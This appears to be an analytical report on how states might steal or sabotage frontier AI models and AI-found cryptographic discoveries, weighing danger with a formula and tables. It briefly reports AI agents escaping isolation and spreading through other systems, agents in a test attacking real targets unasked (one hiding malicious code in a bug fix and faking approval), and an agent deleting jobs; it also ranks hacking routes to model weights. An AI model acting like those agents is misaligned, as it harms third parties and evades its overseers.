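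Methods applied after training are an exception, because they are cheap and work on models that anyone can download. RAND's team suggests these methods could let small groups get much more out of public models. A state with good hackers and few chips might therefore rather steal a method for making a free Chinese model better at hacking than the design of OpenAI's next system. It could also sell or trade a secret that it couldn't use itself. North Korea, which already sells much of what it steals, would be a likely candidate, although there is no public case of it selling or trading stolen AI methods.

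Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say that some innovations give an advantage for only weeks and others for years. Other researchers may quickly find the same thing or something better, and the secret then loses its value. In November 2026 Zhipu released GLM-5.4, with 750 billion parameters. According to The Business Times, the company says a new design lets it match models with two to three trillion parameters. If that is true, a thief who had stolen another developer's method for making models smaller might already find it out of date.

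### Hijacked machines, accounts and keys

An intruder who hijacked a developer's chips might be able to pass off a short job as an ordinary experiment. Training a large model would be harder to hide, because it occupies thousands of chips for weeks or months, and the engineers waiting for those chips would soon ask who was using them. A state that only wants to run one copy of a model has little reason to hijack chips, because it can rent the hardware cheaply.

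It would make more sense for an attacker to run the unreleased model on the developer's own machines than to steal its weights, because only the answers would then have to leave the developer's network. A gigabyte holds about a billion characters of text, or some 2,000 books, so a cap on outbound data that delays a theft of weights for years would hardly affect an attacker taking only answers. Developers can stop this kind of use only by checking who is using the model and what they are asking.

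Stolen accounts and keys work in much the same way and are easier to get. A customer's key usually comes with the normal safeguards, but an employee's or contractor's account may not, as Anthropic found when contractors used Mythos Preview without its biology filters for about two weeks. Even two weeks of access could matter. If an intelligence service ran 20 agents around the clock for that long, they would work 6,720 hours, which is more than three years of full-time work for one person. A small service would gain a good deal if each hour were worth as much as a skilled employee's.

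When the developer closes a stolen account, the thief keeps whatever the model has already produced, such as a list of software flaws or a working program. If the developer logs requests, it can see what the thief asked the model. That risk of exposure makes stolen access a poor choice for a state's most secret projects.

### Unpublished discoveries

A case in cryptography showed how valuable such a discovery might be. On 5 December 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic said that tests of unreleased models had led each company, independently of the other, to weaknesses in cryptographic methods that internet security relies on. The mathematics itself is at fault, not the code, so an ordinary software update can't repair these weaknesses. The companies reported them to the American government and said the weaknesses were not an immediate threat to the public.

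The statement does not name an algorithm. *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the companies won't publish their methods. *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (The Rupture Brief, 2026) adds that they have restricted access to the findings. Anthropic has separately published four papers on another kind of cryptography. *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (Martin, 2026) explains that an attack based on those papers would need more operations than there are atoms in the universe.

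Outsiders can't tell whether the unpublished weaknesses lead to a practical attack or only to a faster theoretical one. The companies' statement is more limited than earlier press reports that they had developed software able to break certain encryption standards. If a practical attack exists, a thief would need mathematicians to understand it and possibly a lot of computing power to carry it out, but wouldn't need to build or run an AI model. Stealing it would therefore suit a state with a strong intelligence service but weak AI.

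Such a discovery would lose its value in stages. Both companies plan to move their systems to newer encryption by the first half of 2027, according to ABC News' *AI models from Anthropic, OpenAI find weaknesses* (2026). American and British authorities aim to complete the wider change by the start of 2031. After that, the weakness would no longer expose new messages, but it could still expose old ones. The NSA says that adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to read later, and nobody can re-encrypt copies that a foreign service has already stored.

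The thief's exclusive advantage might end much sooner. Two companies made such discoveries within a few months of each other, so a third could plausibly do the same, with or without a theft.

### The limit set by compute

Most of the advantages above grow with the number of chips a thief can use. American export rules already required licences for advanced chips going to companies based in China and other countries under an American arms embargo. In May, the US Commerce Department's export control bureau issued guidance confirming that this requirement applied wherever those companies operated (BIS, 2026). The companies could still rent chips that someone else owned in another country.

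In November 2026 the American government moved to close that gap with a rule that BIS said would stop companies from getting around the chip restrictions by working remotely through data centres in third countries. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), exporters have needed a licence since 19 November to supply advanced chips if they know that the data centre will provide significant computing power to companies from the embargoed countries. Data centres that were already providing it have 90 days to get a licence.

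The rule counts computing power as significant above 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its calculations. Linked data centres count as one. Nvidia's H100, a 2022 chip with 80 gigabytes of memory, rates about 15,800, so it takes roughly 760 of them to reach the limit. That number is far too few to train a frontier model, but enough to hold 58 copies of the illustrative one-terabyte model.

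The rule therefore does much more to prevent training than to prevent the use of stolen weights. A state that wanted only a few dozen copies of a stolen model for its hackers could stay below the threshold. It could also hide behind a front company, since the rule depends on what the exporter knows. The rule also formally withdrew a January 2025 export classification for AI model weights. The withdrawal makes little difference to theft, because a thief would not apply for an export licence.

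Compute limits are already a problem for China's leading developers, which are far better supplied than North Korea or Iran. People familiar with Moonshot told Reuters that the company expected the time between major releases to grow from six months to at least a year if it lost all its overseas computing, according to The Business Times. Zhipu had planned to release GLM-5.5, a model of about 3 trillion parameters, in November. One source blamed the delay partly on better defences against distillation and said the new rule could push the release into 2027.

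These sources are anonymous, and Chinese companies might want Washington to think the restrictions work, or want Beijing to think they need help. But the account is plausible. A country that steals a model avoids the cost of training it, but still needs chips to train the next model and to give millions of people access to the stolen one.

### How quickly a stolen model loses value

The value of stolen weights also depends on how much better they are than weights anyone can download for free. Epoch AI estimates that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have been four months behind the best closed ones on average. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how much earlier a commercial model had reached the same score as an open-weight one. By this measure, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights in November, and several other major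 open-weight models were roughly two to six months behind at release.

These figures may understate the gap. *How far behind are open models?* found a lag of 4 to 6 months on public tests but 8 to 10 months on private ones, whose questions developers can't see, possibly because some open-weight models are overfitted to the public tests. Raschka also notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, and thieves would presumably target those.

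The delay between break-in and use shortens this lead. With compression, the illustrative model would take 144 days to copy at 1 gigabyte a day. If its lead were four months, a free model would have matched it before the copy was complete. A developer therefore doesn't have to keep a model's weights safe forever, as long as stealing them takes longer than the model stays ahead. A slow copy gives much less protection to an unreleased model with a year's lead.

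Meanwhile, the compute used to train frontier models grows about fivefold a year, according to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, and better methods roughly triple what that compute can achieve, so effective compute grows about fifteenfold a year. The same improvements in methods would let someone train a model equal to the stolen one with about a third of the original compute after one year and a ninth after two.

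A stolen model still works after it becomes outdated. If it could find flaws in a certain type of industrial controller on the day of the theft, it can still find them a year later, and many owners of such equipment are slow to install fixes. But the thief loses the advantage over everyone else, including defenders who have newer models. That loss matters a great deal in a race to build the best AI, though it matters little for some other purposes.

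### The theft in *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* (2025), the best-known account of a weight theft, is a fictional scenario by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors. It describes a race between an American company, OpenBrain, and a Chinese rival, DeepCent. In the scenario, China's spies regularly steal algorithmic secrets, but they believe they may be able to steal a full set of weights only once, because OpenBrain will notice and improve its security. China's leaders therefore have to choose between stealing the current model and waiting for a better one.

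AI 2027 describes a scenario in which China waits until February 2027 to steal a model called Agent-2 from OpenBrain, a fictional American developer. Agent-2 triples the pace of OpenBrain's research on methods, so the theft gives China a research workforce as well as a product. The theft nearly closes the gap between the two sides, but OpenBrain has more compute and soon pulls ahead again. The American president retaliates by ordering cyber attacks on DeepCent, OpenBrain's Chinese rival, but they do little serious damage because China has isolated its main data centres.

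The choice of when to steal is the most realistic part of the scenario. Current figures make that choice harder, because they put free models only about four months behind the leading ones. A thief who strikes too early gets something that will soon be available to everyone, while one who waits may face better defences. In the scenario, even a successful theft gives China only a temporary gain, which agrees with the evidence on compute.

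Critics of the scenario question its assumptions. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI's effects depend on how fast organisations learn to use it, and that this learning takes much longer than building a better model. On their view, a government that stole Agent-2 would still have to change how its laboratories and ministries work, and might lose its advantage before it finished. Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, argues in *My response to AI 2027* (2025) that the scenario underestimates defence, because AI that can find software flaws can also help programmers fix them before anyone attacks.

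The first objection is weaker for hacking than for most other uses, because a small group of hackers can start using a new model within days, as state groups did with Artex. Buterin's objection is stronger in the long run than in the short run, because defenders need time to find the flaws, repair them and get everyone to install the repairs.

*AI 2027* is less useful for judging Russia, North Korea or Iran, because the thief in its scenario already has a leading AI company and a large share of the world's chips. A state without these could use a copy of Agent-2 as a good tool for a few specialised teams, but it would not be able to join the AI race.

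### Sabotage instead of theft

A state can also improve its relative position by damaging a competitor's project, which requires no chips, researchers or transfer of large files. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that the threat of such sabotage could deter countries from trying to gain overwhelming power through AI. Each country would expect others to respond to an attempt, first with covert cyber attacks on the training and in the extreme case with physical attacks on data centres. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction, by analogy with nuclear mutual assured destruction.

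The threat works only if rivals know when a project is becoming dangerous. Jason Ross Arnold argues in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that they often won't. They might track the number of chips and miss an advance in methods that needs few chips, or they might misread harmless work and attack. Hendrycks and Adam Khoja replied in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025) that deterrence, even if imperfect, is still better than the alternatives.

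It is also unclear how long sabotage would delay a developer. Developers save copies of a model at intervals during training, so destroying the current run might set them back only days. Crude damage is also easy to spot, as it was when an AI agent deleted jobs at Anthropic. Subtle errors that make a model slightly worse could cause much longer delays, but the attacker would need to understand the training well and stay hidden for months.

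China might gain from delaying an American developer because its own companies could catch up in the meantime. North Korea has no competing project, so it would gain little from a delay. It would have more reason to steal a model or demand a ransom. Sabotage would also help all the victim's other competitors, whether or not the attacker wanted that.

### Does better hacking lead to better AI?

One fear about state hacking is that hackers could use AI to steal a better model, then use that model to hack more effectively and steal an even better one. If every step worked, a state with modest AI could reach the frontier without training a frontier model itself.

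The link from better AI to better hacking is the best supported. In the Hacktron case, researchers who had struggled with one Claude model succeeded with the next. But hackers can benefit from better AI without stealing it, because free models keep improving. According to Epoch AI, the open-weight model GLM 5.3 built attacks on Firefox for roughly $1,000 each. A stolen model therefore helps hackers only to the extent that it is better than the models they could already download.

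The link from better hacking to stolen weights is much weaker. AI has helped people reach employees' accounts and internal forums at AI companies, but there is no public case of it helping anyone steal a frontier model's weights. A sufficiently good hacker might get around strict limits on outgoing data if software enforces them, as OpenAI's agents got around their isolation, but would find limits built into cables and hardware much harder to bypass. The loop also requires the hackers to succeed repeatedly. After the first theft, the developer will probably be more careful, if it notices, and it will have a newer model to help with its defence.

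Even a series of perfect thefts would give a state at most what the developer had at the time of the latest theft, so theft alone can't put the state ahead. To overtake the developer, the state would have to use the stolen model for its own research. It might get good ideas for experiments from the model, but running those experiments takes far more chips than using the model to hack.

The main obstacle therefore depends on what the state wants. If it only wants to improve its hacking, the hard part is stealing the weights, because a few dozen chips are enough to run them. If it wants to build better AI than its victim, the hard part is getting enough compute, and hacking can do little to provide that beyond helping the state smuggle or rent chips. China is the only one of the four states that could plausibly do both, but it also needs the theft least. For Russia, North Korea and Iran, the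 loop would probably stop after one turn, leaving them with an increasingly outdated stolen model.

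## Which capabilities add most danger for a state strong in hacking but weak in AI

A stolen capability adds danger only if a state can get it, can use it, and could not do as much harm without it. A simple formula combines the three conditions:

added danger = g × u × (H − A)

Here g is the chance that the state gets the capability within a year, and u is the chance that it can then use the capability. H is the harm it could do with the capability, and A is the harm it could do anyway with its best alternative. Because the factors multiply, the product is small if any of them is near zero. For example, an excellent stolen model adds almost no danger if a free one is nearly as good, because the difference between H and A is then small.

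### A worked comparison of three states

The table applies the formula to the theft of an unreleased frontier model's weights. All the numbers are invented for illustration, and harm is measured in arbitrary points.

| State and use of the model | Chance of getting it (g) | Chance of being able to use it (u) | Extra harm (H − A) | Added danger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North Korea, for hacking | 2% | 80% | 30 | 0.48 |
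| Russia, for hacking | 5% | 80% | 30 | 1.20 |
| China, for hacking | 10% | 90% | 10 | 0.90 |
| North Korea, for AI research | 2% | 1% | 60 | 0.01 |
| Russia, for AI research | 5% | 5% | 60 | 0.15 |
| China, for AI research | 10% | 60% | 40 | 2.40 |

China has the best chance of stealing the weights, but they would add the least to its hacking because it already has many hackers and strong models of its own. All three states can probably get the few dozen chips a hacking team would need, so the chance of using the model hardly affects the order in the first three rows.

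Small changes to the other inputs do affect the ranking. If the extra harm for China were 15 points instead of 10, its score would be 1.35 and it would overtake Russia. If North Korea placed a worker inside a developer or a cloud partner and its chance of getting the weights rose from 2 to 6 per cent, it would score 1.44 and come first. Any ranking of these states as hacking threats therefore depends on guesses about access and about how good the free alternatives are.

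For AI research, the order depends almost entirely on u, which mostly reflects compute. North Korea would score only 0.6 even if it were certain to get the weights. To match China, Russia would need an 80 per cent chance of getting them.

The points depend on an unstated value judgement, since a stolen billion dollars and a failed power grid have no common unit of harm. They are also based on the assumption that a state will use every capability it has, which is doubtful for some weapons.

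### Hacking abilities that would bring a state closest to frontier AI

The next table ranks five hacking abilities by how much a large improvement in each would help a state get a developer's model weights. The order is a judgement based on past break-ins and on how developers protect their models.

| Rank | Ability | Why it matters | How much AI helps now |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Taking over cloud identities | One false identity can satisfy several controls at once | Considerably with stolen logins; no public case of a forged key |
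| 2 | Finding zero-days | They can defeat limits that software enforces | More than with any other ability here |
| 3 | Compromising suppliers | Developers trust their suppliers' software and staff | Increasingly, but with serious errors |
| 4 | Placing insiders | They have legitimate access, though seldom to weights | With applications and documents, much less after that |
| 5 | Running long operations unattended | It saves labour and suits a slow theft | For hours or days; unproven over months |

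The ability to attack cloud identities adds the most danger because developers keep copies of their weights with several cloud providers, whose identity systems control who can open the files. Hackers linked to China and Russia have already used false or forgotten identities to get into Microsoft. AI agents are good at the tedious work of trying large numbers of stolen logins and recording what each one opens. OpenAI's escaped agents spread through Hugging Face's systems this way.

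AI has improved the search for zero-days more than any other ability in the table, as the undergraduates in Changsha showed. Finding zero-days ranks second because a zero-day often gets an intruder only to the edge of a network, while the right identity may give direct access to the files. A state would probably need both, since even a genuine administrator may face a limit on outgoing data.

An experiment in July 2026 showed how far AI can go in attacking suppliers. Britain's AISI ran one hacking challenge 122 times with several models, without their usual safeguards and with access to the internet. In ten runs, the models took a total of 19 actions against real targets that nobody had told them to attack, according to the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions. In the most serious, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software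 project by hiding it in a genuine bug fix, and used a second account it controlled to make the change look approved.

The agent showed initiative in making the attempt but poor judgement in picking the wrong project. A state's hackers could correct for this by choosing the target themselves. North Korea already attacks suppliers well without this help, and would mainly gain the ability to attack more of them at once.

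Insiders rank fourth only because so few employees can access the model weights. They would rank first for algorithmic secrets, which hundreds of researchers need to read. AI can fabricate a convincing job applicant and might do much of a remote worker's job, so one operator could hold several jobs at once. Recruiting an existing employee still depends largely on an intelligence officer winning that person's trust.

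Long unattended operations come last because a large service can assign people to watch an intrusion. For a small service, they might matter more than any other capability in the table. Anthropic studied 832 accounts it had banned for hacking-related abuse between March 2025 and March 2026. It concluded that orchestration, or directing many tools and steps as one operation, now distinguishes high-risk users from low-risk ones better than technical skill does. The study covers only users Anthropic caught, so it may miss the most careful hackers.

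### AI abilities that would be most dangerous once obtained

For North Korea and Russia, AI hacking ability probably adds the most danger, followed by help with biological and chemical weapons and then by automated AI research. For China, automated AI research adds the most danger.

Hacking ranks first for the weaker AI states because they already have the teams, the targets and a long record of attacks, so they could use it at once. A better hacking model also raises their chance of stealing everything else, including the next model, which adds to the danger from the other capabilities in the table. The case for ranking hacking first is weakened by the high value of A, since a state can download a capable hacking model today.

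Biological weapons could do far more harm than most cyber attacks, but a state may already have weapons expertise that a terrorist group lacks. The US State Department has assessed that both Russia and North Korea have offensive biological weapons programmes. Governments have also linked North Korea to a nerve agent attack in Malaysia in 2017 and Russia to one in England in 2018. A model that explained how to make a known chemical weapon would add little to what these states' chemists already know.

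AI could help such a programme more by replacing experts it can't hire. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) defines a threshold for novel weapons that could cause harm comparable to COVID-19 or worse. A model crosses it if a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading universities could use the model in place of a world-leading specialist, of whom there may be only a few hundred. This description fits a small state programme quite closely, because a country under sanctions may well have laboratories and money but no way to recruit one of those specialists.

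In August Anthropic said it was acting as though its models could significantly help relevant actors make, obtain or use such weapons, Webull reported. This precaution doesn't mean that anyone has demonstrated the ability. A state would also have to test and produce whatever the model designed, which takes time and may attract attention.

Automated AI research has the largest potential effect because it could speed up work on all the other capabilities. But a state with few chips couldn't run enough experiments to overtake a leading developer. Anthropic considers AI research automated when a model could replace all of the company's research staff at a competitive cost, or when the rate of AI progress doubles and automation is plausibly the cause.

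### The encryption discoveries

A state that is strong in hacking but weak in AI could gain more from stealing a document than from stealing a model. The best current candidate is a document describing AI companies' unpublished discoveries about existing cryptography. On 2 December 2026, the NSA said that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use". *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that the NSA and two other American agencies issued a joint statement the same day describing the threat as neither immediate nor widespread.

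On 3 December, Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, said the discovery the NSA had referred to was new and valid, as Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*. He said it concerned different algorithms from ML-KEM and ML-DSA, two new standards meant to withstand quantum computers. Many people had first assumed that the NSA meant research on those two standards, which Anthropic had published two days before the NSA's statement. Whitehouse's agency had learned of the other discovery through classified channels. He didn't expect criminals to be able to exploit it, and said it would remain "the domain of national security". If he is right, mostly states will be able to exploit it.

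Neither agency has named the algorithms. The cryptographer Filippo Valsorda, quoted by Tsai (2026) in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*, thinks 256-bit elliptic curves are probably broken or much weaker than people believed, and that RSA, an older method, might be safe for a while. He expects the attack to run on ordinary computers, because a faster quantum method would pose little threat without much better quantum computers. Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, who said he had been briefed, advised people to assume the problem affects anything using RSA or elliptic curves.

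In its guidance, the NSA tells operators to remove several methods and accepts larger versions of RSA as a stopgap, which gives Valsorda some support. But Matishak and Martin point out that none of these methods are approved for the systems concerned, so the removal list may only repeat existing rules. Prince's broader warning is harder to dismiss because he had been briefed, though he may have been erring on the side of caution.

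Elliptic-curve cryptography protects data because it is easy to compute a public key from a private key but very hard to do the reverse. The best publicly known general attack needs about 2^128 steps to recover the private key of a 256-bit curve. A hypothetical machine performing a billion billion steps a second would take roughly ten trillion years. If a new method needed only 2^80 steps, the same machine would take two weeks, though perhaps only the richest states could afford one. If it needed 2^60 steps, a machine a million times slower would finish in about two weeks, which would put the attack within North Korea's reach.

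The figures of 2^80 and 2^60 are hypothetical, but they show why the exact size of the weakness matters, since a discovery can alarm mathematicians even if the weakness is too small for a spy to use.

A practical attack would let a state read some of the messages it had recorded earlier. It might also let the state forge digital signatures, which computers use to check software updates, logins and cryptocurrency payments. A hacker who could forge the right signature could take over a cloud identity without stealing its key, and might then reach a model's weights. North Korea's hackers could use the attack more immediately to steal cryptocurrency. Bitcoin relies on a 256-bit elliptic curve. Hours after the American warning, four wallets that had been inactive for almost 17 years each moved 50 bitcoins to newer kinds of address.

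Under the formula, such a document could add more danger than a model. Suppose that North Korea is twice as likely to steal the document as the weights, because it is small enough to email, but half as likely to be able to use it, because using it takes mathematicians and computing power. If the extra harm is also twice as large, because no free alternative exists, the added danger is 0.04 × 0.4 × 60, or 0.96, which is double the figure for the model's weights.

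Defenders can reduce this value faster than they could recover a stolen model. Whitehouse said that quantum-resistant encryption already protects about 70 per cent of British internet traffic. The remaining weakness will last longest in equipment whose owners can't update it. Sabin (2026) notes in *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings* that some devices keep the same protections for their entire working lives. Otto (2026) adds in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* that officials have not said anyone has broken current encryption.

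### The developers' own thresholds for stronger security

AI developers also rank dangerous capabilities when they decide how well to protect a model's weights. Their ranking differs from the one above, mainly in where they put hacking.

| Ability | Security that Anthropic recommends for the weights |
|---|---|
| Helping people with basic technical training make known biological or chemical weapons | Precautions against opportunistic theft |
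| Replacing scarce experts in making novel ones | Roughly RAND SL4 |
| Automating AI research | Roughly RAND SL4 |
| Hacking | No threshold |

The July 2026 version of Anthropic's policy makes these recommendations for the whole industry, and the company doesn't promise to follow them if other developers don't. For novel weapons, it plans to maintain protections at least as strong as its ASL-3 standard, which doesn't cover the leading state attackers. For automated research, it promises ambitious projects to explore unusual forms of security but doesn't commit to a particular level of security.

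Anthropic went further in its first policy, promising to pause development if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level, as GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* recounts. Anthropic now argues that a pause by one careful company could let the least careful ones set the pace. It still says it would delay a highly capable model if it had clear evidence that no competitor would soon have one.

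Google DeepMind's 2025 framework recommended roughly SL2 security for models that were dangerous at hacking or could help with biological or chemical weapons, and SL4 for models that could fully automate AI research. OpenAI's 2025 framework required stronger security for models that reached a "High" level of ability in hacking, biology and chemistry, or AI self-improvement. All three companies were concerned about automated research, but only Anthropic had no security threshold for hacking.

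The usual reason for leaving hacking out is that even a very damaging cyber attack is unlikely to be a catastrophe on the scale of a pandemic. thezvi accepts that reasoning in principle but thinks a developer has to deal with hacking in practice. The formula supports this criticism because hacking ability increases the chance of stealing every other ability on the list. A developer that assesses hacking only by its direct harm will therefore underestimate it. Anthropic considered hacking when it restricted access to its Mythos models, but those restrictions would not apply to a state that stole the weights.

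Anthropic's reasoning on the lower weapons threshold also applies poorly to states. When it excluded insiders recruited by states from its ASL-3 standard in May 2025, it explained that the danger came from large numbers of people using a model without safeguards. It considered this more likely to result from a widely shared way around the safeguards than from theft. This reasoning is sensible for amateurs, since a thief may keep the model private, but a state needs only one copy and one team. In March 2025, Anthropic had a threshold for models that could substantially help "moderately resourced state programs" with such weapons, but its current wording refers to well-resourced teams in general.

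SL4 may be too low. Anthropic says developers should show that even theft by teams backed by leading states wouldn't make catastrophic harm significantly more likely. But RAND designed SL4 to stop OC4 operations, and the most capable states can also run OC5 operations. Anthropic partly allows for this by saying that the level should depend on the strongest plausible attacker who isn't bound by a credible safety regime. China and Russia aren't bound by one now, so by Anthropic's reasoning the appropriate level could be SL5.

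### Whether open-weight models make theft unnecessary

The most serious objection to this is that a state does not need to steal a model it can download. Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro is one example. According to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026), Moonshot removed material about cyber attacks from the model's training data, and its score on a hacking test fell from 90.5 to 81 per cent, still well above the previous model's 33 per cent.

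The reduction is much smaller than the gain from one model to the next. Most of the hacking ability seems to have come from better coding and reasoning. A state could also train the model further on its own records of past attacks, which would restore some of what Moonshot removed. It could make up for some failures by running the model again, although a model tends to fail repeatedly on the same hard tasks.

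On this evidence, a state that wants help with ordinary hacking has little reason to risk a difficult theft. Good free models raise A in the formula. If they cut the extra harm from 30 points to 10, Russia's score for hacking falls from 1.20 to 0.40.

Those who worry about theft reply that a thief would take the best model available, including any that the developer hasn't released, rather than one that free models have matched. How far ahead unreleased models are depends on the measure. Anthropic's internal Model 2 was only 1.5 points ahead on the company's general index of ability, which thezvi equates to about a month of progress. But on a test of how well models could substitute for Anthropic's researchers, it scored 62.8 per cent, against 50.3 for Mythos 5. The gap therefore seems widest in AI research, the ability that a state with few chips is least able to use.

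Even a short lead in hacking can be valuable at the start. The first group to search a widely used program with a better model may find flaws that nobody has fixed. Six months later, defenders may have repaired them. Anthropic tries to give defenders this lead through Project Glasswing, which lets selected organisations use its restricted models to secure important software before others get similar abilities. A thief would gain less by stealing Mythos after those organisations had finished than by stealing it earlier.

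A state might be able to get the restricted model, Mythos 5, by stealing the weights of Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic sells to the public. The two models have the same weights and differ only in that Fable 5 has broader filters around it. Any cloud partner that runs Fable 5 on its own machines therefore also holds the more dangerous model.

Free models are also an unreliable substitute because Chinese companies decide whether to publish them. Moonshot has already weakened one ability in a model before releasing it, and the Chinese government could stop companies from publishing models it considered too useful to other countries' hackers. Russia and North Korea would then have a stronger reason to steal models, possibly from China.

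The objection therefore holds for most hacking but is much weaker for the hardest targets. A state can use Kimi to rob poorly defended companies, but to break into an AI developer, whose defenders have the newest models, it might need a model as good as theirs.

### Deterrence and states' own caution

A state that can use a stolen capability may still choose not to, which suggests adding willingness as a fourth factor. Suppose a government were 90 per cent likely to use a stolen hacking ability but only 1 per cent likely to use a biological weapon. The weapon would then have to cause 90 times as much extra harm to add as much danger. A pandemic could cause that much harm, so biological weapons still matter, but the low probability of their use helps explain why hacking ranks first for most purposes.

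A state has good reason not to release a pathogen, since it could face retaliation and the disease could spread to its own population. Fear of retaliation does little to prevent the theft of a model, because governments spy on one another constantly and usually respond with indictments, sanctions or their own spying. North Korea keeps stealing despite heavy sanctions. The victim must also discover the theft and identify the thief before it can retaliate, and the spread of shared hacking tools makes that harder.

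States have their own reasons to be careful with a stolen model. In AISI's experiment, the agents attacked real organisations without instructions and chose at least one target by mistake. A military service that let such a model run unattended could attack a hospital or an ally's network, and the victim might not believe it was an accident. The thief would also know less about the model's faults than its developer, and might suspect the developer of hiding a trap in it.

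China's government has expressed some of this concern in public. In September 2026 its internet regulator issued non-binding guidance that listed "loss of control" among the core risks of AI. Martin reports that a day earlier Chen Yixin, head of the Ministry of State Security, wrote that AI had brought a "disruptive upgrade" in hacking and named Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as signs of it.

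That fear could make China more careful in using AI models, but also more willing to steal one. A security minister who believes that American models threaten his country's infrastructure has an obvious reason to want a copy, if only to see what the model can find. Chen didn't mention China's own offensive use of AI. Leaked documents that Martin describes appear to show a state-backed Chinese platform for rehearsing attacks on neighbouring countries' infrastructure, and perhaps for training AI to support them. It seems China could worry about losing control of AI and still prepare to use it against other countries.
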